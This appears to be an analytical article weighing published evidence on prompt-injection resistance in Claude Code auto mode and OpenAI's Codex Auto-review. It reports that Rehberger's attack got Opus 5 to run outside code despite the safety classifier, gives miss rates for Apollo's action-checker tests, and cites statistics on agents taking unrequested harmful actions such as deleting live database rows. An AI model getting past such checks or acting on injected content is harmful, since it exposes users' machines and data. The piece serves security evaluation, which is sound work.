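| Software | Claude Code 2.1.205 and OpenAI's Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July |
| Models | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 at high effort; GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort |
| Attacks | 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten runs each |
| Success | An irreversible action that could harm the user, such as data theft, fraud or phishing for passwords |

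| Agent | Success rate with automatic review | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three Claude models | 0% (auto mode) | 0.09% on average (bypassPermissions mode) |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% (Auto-review mode) | 19.03% (Full Access mode) |

Anthropic writes that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models, which could mean 720 for each model or 720 in total. Each model almost certainly faced 720 attempts in each mode, because the 0.09% average is too low for a total of 720. A single success in 720 attempts would be 0.14%, while two successes in 2,160 attempts (three times 720) give 0.09%. For Codex, the percentages correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts.

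The definition of success is sensible for an agent that can do lasting damage, but it leaves out attacks that only slant an answer. Anthropic doesn't say how Trajectory Labs judged the runs, or how many of the users' ordinary tasks the agents finished during the test.

### Auto mode had almost nothing to stop

Anthropic also published results with auto mode off, which make the zero much easier to interpret. Two attacks succeeded without auto mode and none with it. If auto mode had no effect, each success would have been equally likely to occur in either set of runs, and both would have occurred in the unprotected set one time in four. The zero mostly reflects the models' own resistance to the attacks. Anthropic says it included the unprotected runs to illustrate the power of layered defences, but attacks that almost never succeed against the models alone can't illustrate that.

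The test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer. Successes against GPT-5.6 Sol fell 69% in Auto-review mode, from 137 to 42, although the two Codex modes may differ in other ways.

The comparison between the companies has two weaknesses. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review in the week before the post, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results. Both agents also used browser tools built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not include the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. For that reason, Anthropic advises treating the results as a measurement of the underlying model.

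The post also doesn't report how many scenarios were broken. The 42 successes in Auto-review mode could have come from 42 scenarios or as few as five. If they came from five, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all five would favor the same one of two equally good systems. The 137 successes in Full Access mode must have come from at least 14 scenarios, so the gap between the unprotected agents is much harder to explain by chance.

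### From 0.42% to 4.1%

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate that depends on how many of the 720 runs count as separate evidence. The bounds below apply to each Claude model, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

| Assumption | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All runs independent (ρ = 0) | 720 | 0.42% |
| Runs of a scenario partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 131 | 2.3% |
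| Runs of a scenario always end the same way (ρ = 1) | 72 | 4.1% |

All three models faced the same 72 scenarios, so testing three models doesn't triple the evidence. For a claim about other scenarios of the same kind, the safest upper bound on the success rate is 4.1%, which counts each scenario once. This bound still assumes that the 72 are a fair sample of such scenarios.

### Whether the attacks adapted

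Anthropic hadn't seen these scenarios, so it couldn't have trained its models or tuned auto mode on them, which is a strength of the test. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't among those reported, so they were adaptive against that model but static against everything in the results table.

Tuning the attacks on Opus 4.7, a Claude model, could bias the comparison with Codex in either direction. The attacks might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol. But Anthropic may have found the same weaknesses in Opus 4.7 and fixed them in later Claude models, which would make the attacks unusually weak against those models.

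The Opus 5 system card warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security". It also reports an adaptive coding test with the scan of tool results on but no action checker. The attacker succeeded in 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 and broke 4 of 40 scenarios, compared with 13 without the scan. If the true rate in Trajectory Labs' test had also been 0.18%, 720 independent attempts would still have produced no successes about 27% of the time. So a result of no successes in 720 attempts is compatible with weaknesses that a persistent attacker could find.

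### Ten successes in 15 runs

The security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an attack outside the set got Opus 5 in auto mode to run his code in 3 of 5, 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 runs.

The exact 95% interval is 15% to 95% for 3 successes in 5 runs, and 28% to 99% for 4 in 5. Rehberger says that the sample is small. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* gave the success rate as "up to 80%", which is the best of three results. If all three versions of the attack had a true success rate of two in three, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of them succeeded in at least four of its five runs.

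But even 15% is far above 4.1%, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference between the two tests. They used different attacks. Trajectory Labs took a fixed list and counted every result, while Rehberger looked for an attack that would get past auto mode. His result shows that such an attack exists, and 15 runs are plenty to show that. Crosley also concludes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that both results are true, because Rehberger's attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios.

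The attack may not even belong to the same category. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, a blog post named after Rehberger's, accepts a reader's objection that this isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows malicious instructions from the website. On that definition, the attack would not contradict Anthropic's 0% for prompt injection. But it still runs a stranger's code on the programmer's computer, so a buyer should ask which other kinds of attack a "prompt injection" figure leaves out.

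### Why neither figure is the rate a user faces

Suppose, for simplicity, that attacks like Rehberger's succeed two times in three and all others fail. If one attack in 100 is of his kind, the overall success rate is 0.7%, and 72 scenarios drawn at random would include none of that kind 48% of the time. If one in ten is of his kind, the overall rate is 6.7%, and the chance of missing them all falls to about 1 in 2,000. A random sample of 72 with no such attacks would be good evidence against the one-in-ten figure but hardly any against the one-in-100 figure. But the 72 scenarios weren't a random sample of everything attackers might do, so they can't rule out either figure.

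A user's risk also depends on how often her agent encounters attacks. For example, a programmer whose agent reads 5,000 outside pages a year, one in 10,000 of which carries an attack, would encounter one attack every two years. If 1% of attacks are like Rehberger's, she can expect a successful one about every 300 years. If criminals copy his method until it makes up half of all attacks, she can expect one every six years. Her agent is the same in both cases, and neither test measured the share of attacks that use his method.

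If she runs the agent in an isolated container with no passwords and restricted network access, there may be nothing worth stealing even if the same attack runs its code. Rehberger recommends this kind of isolation and argues that auto mode is no substitute for it.

### Anthropic's response

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the company told him the behaviour was working as designed. In his paraphrase, it called auto mode a convenience feature that is backed by a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative". The Register said Anthropic hadn't answered its request for comment, so the public account of the company's reasoning comes from Rehberger.

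That position is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's staff had presented the feature. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying a few weeks before the launch that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". wunderwuzzi reports that Boris Cherny, also of Anthropic, posted that layered defences could bring indirect prompt injection on unseen attacks down to approximately zero. Both claims cover a much wider population than 72 scenarios. Willison, who accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, asked for more independent confirmation almost three weeks before Rehberger published.

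Anthropic was more careful in the announcement, where it wrote that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and still recommended that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Rehberger also noticed a failure that an attack success rate wouldn't record. In a few runs, according to Willison, Claude detected that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode, which had let the attack through, blocked the command. A tester who counted every block as a stopped attack would have credited auto mode for these blocks.

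### The browser test and Apollo's miss rate

A second result of zero successes is better evidence that auto mode works. It comes from the 129 browser scenarios in the Opus 5 system card. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack, and a program judged whether each attack succeeded. The table shows results with the models' reasoning mode on.

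| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 | 1 |

In this test, attackers broke more than half of the scenarios against the unprotected Mythos 5 and none with auto mode on, a difference far too large to be chance. For Opus 5 alone, the fall is smaller, from 3.7% to 0%, but still much more informative than Trajectory Labs' fall from 0.09%, which left almost no room for improvement. Counting only the 129 scenarios, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% for each model with no successes.

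Anthropic designed and ran these tests itself. It ran them in Claude Cowork, a different Anthropic product, so the result doesn't measure Claude Code. The baseline is also artificial, because Cowork always scans tool results, even when auto mode is off, and Anthropic removed that scan to measure the bare model. So a Cowork customer who switches auto mode on would probably get a smaller reduction than the table suggests.

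Another test comes closer to isolating the action checker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and counted how many the checker missed. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the checker. Anthropic reports in the August post that the miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

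The attacks Apollo had held back are the fairer test. The improved checker caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it started with a 12% miss rate on these attacks too, the new rate would be nearly 8%. Anthropic cautions that Apollo built the attacks to find failures, so the 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic. Still, a checker can miss a fair number of harmful actions in one test and be part of a system against which no attack succeeds in another, because in the second test the model refuses nearly every attack before the checker has to act.

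### The 2.4% and the 6.3%

The post's most quotable figures come from real use and have little to do with attackers. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and assessed how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Among the flagged sessions, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained unrequested harm of grade 7 or above, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval.

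The 2.4% figure is the share of flagged auto-mode sessions that caused serious harm, not the share of all auto-mode sessions. The post doesn't say what share of sessions the safety systems flag, and the comparison between manual and auto mode also depends on how often each is flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode ones. The percentages then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. The real shares may be very different, but the two percentages alone can't rule this out.

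The users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on systems where a mistake could cause serious damage. Anthropic gives no session counts, so a reader can't calculate an interval either.

A controlled study in the same post avoids the problem of self-selection. In the middle of a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In Anthropic's paired counts, auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved and missed six that they refused. This is strong evidence that the checker catches more obviously dangerous commands than a tired person does. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may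 have been less careful than at work. The study also didn't test attacks in which each step looks harmless.

The strongest claim that the evidence on Claude Code and prompt injection supports is narrower than "no attack succeeded". In the versions available on 17 July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode resisted all 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios in ten runs each. This puts the success rate of similar, non-adaptive attacks below about 4% if the scenarios were representative. However, at least one attack of another kind has since worked on Opus 5 in 10 of 15 runs.
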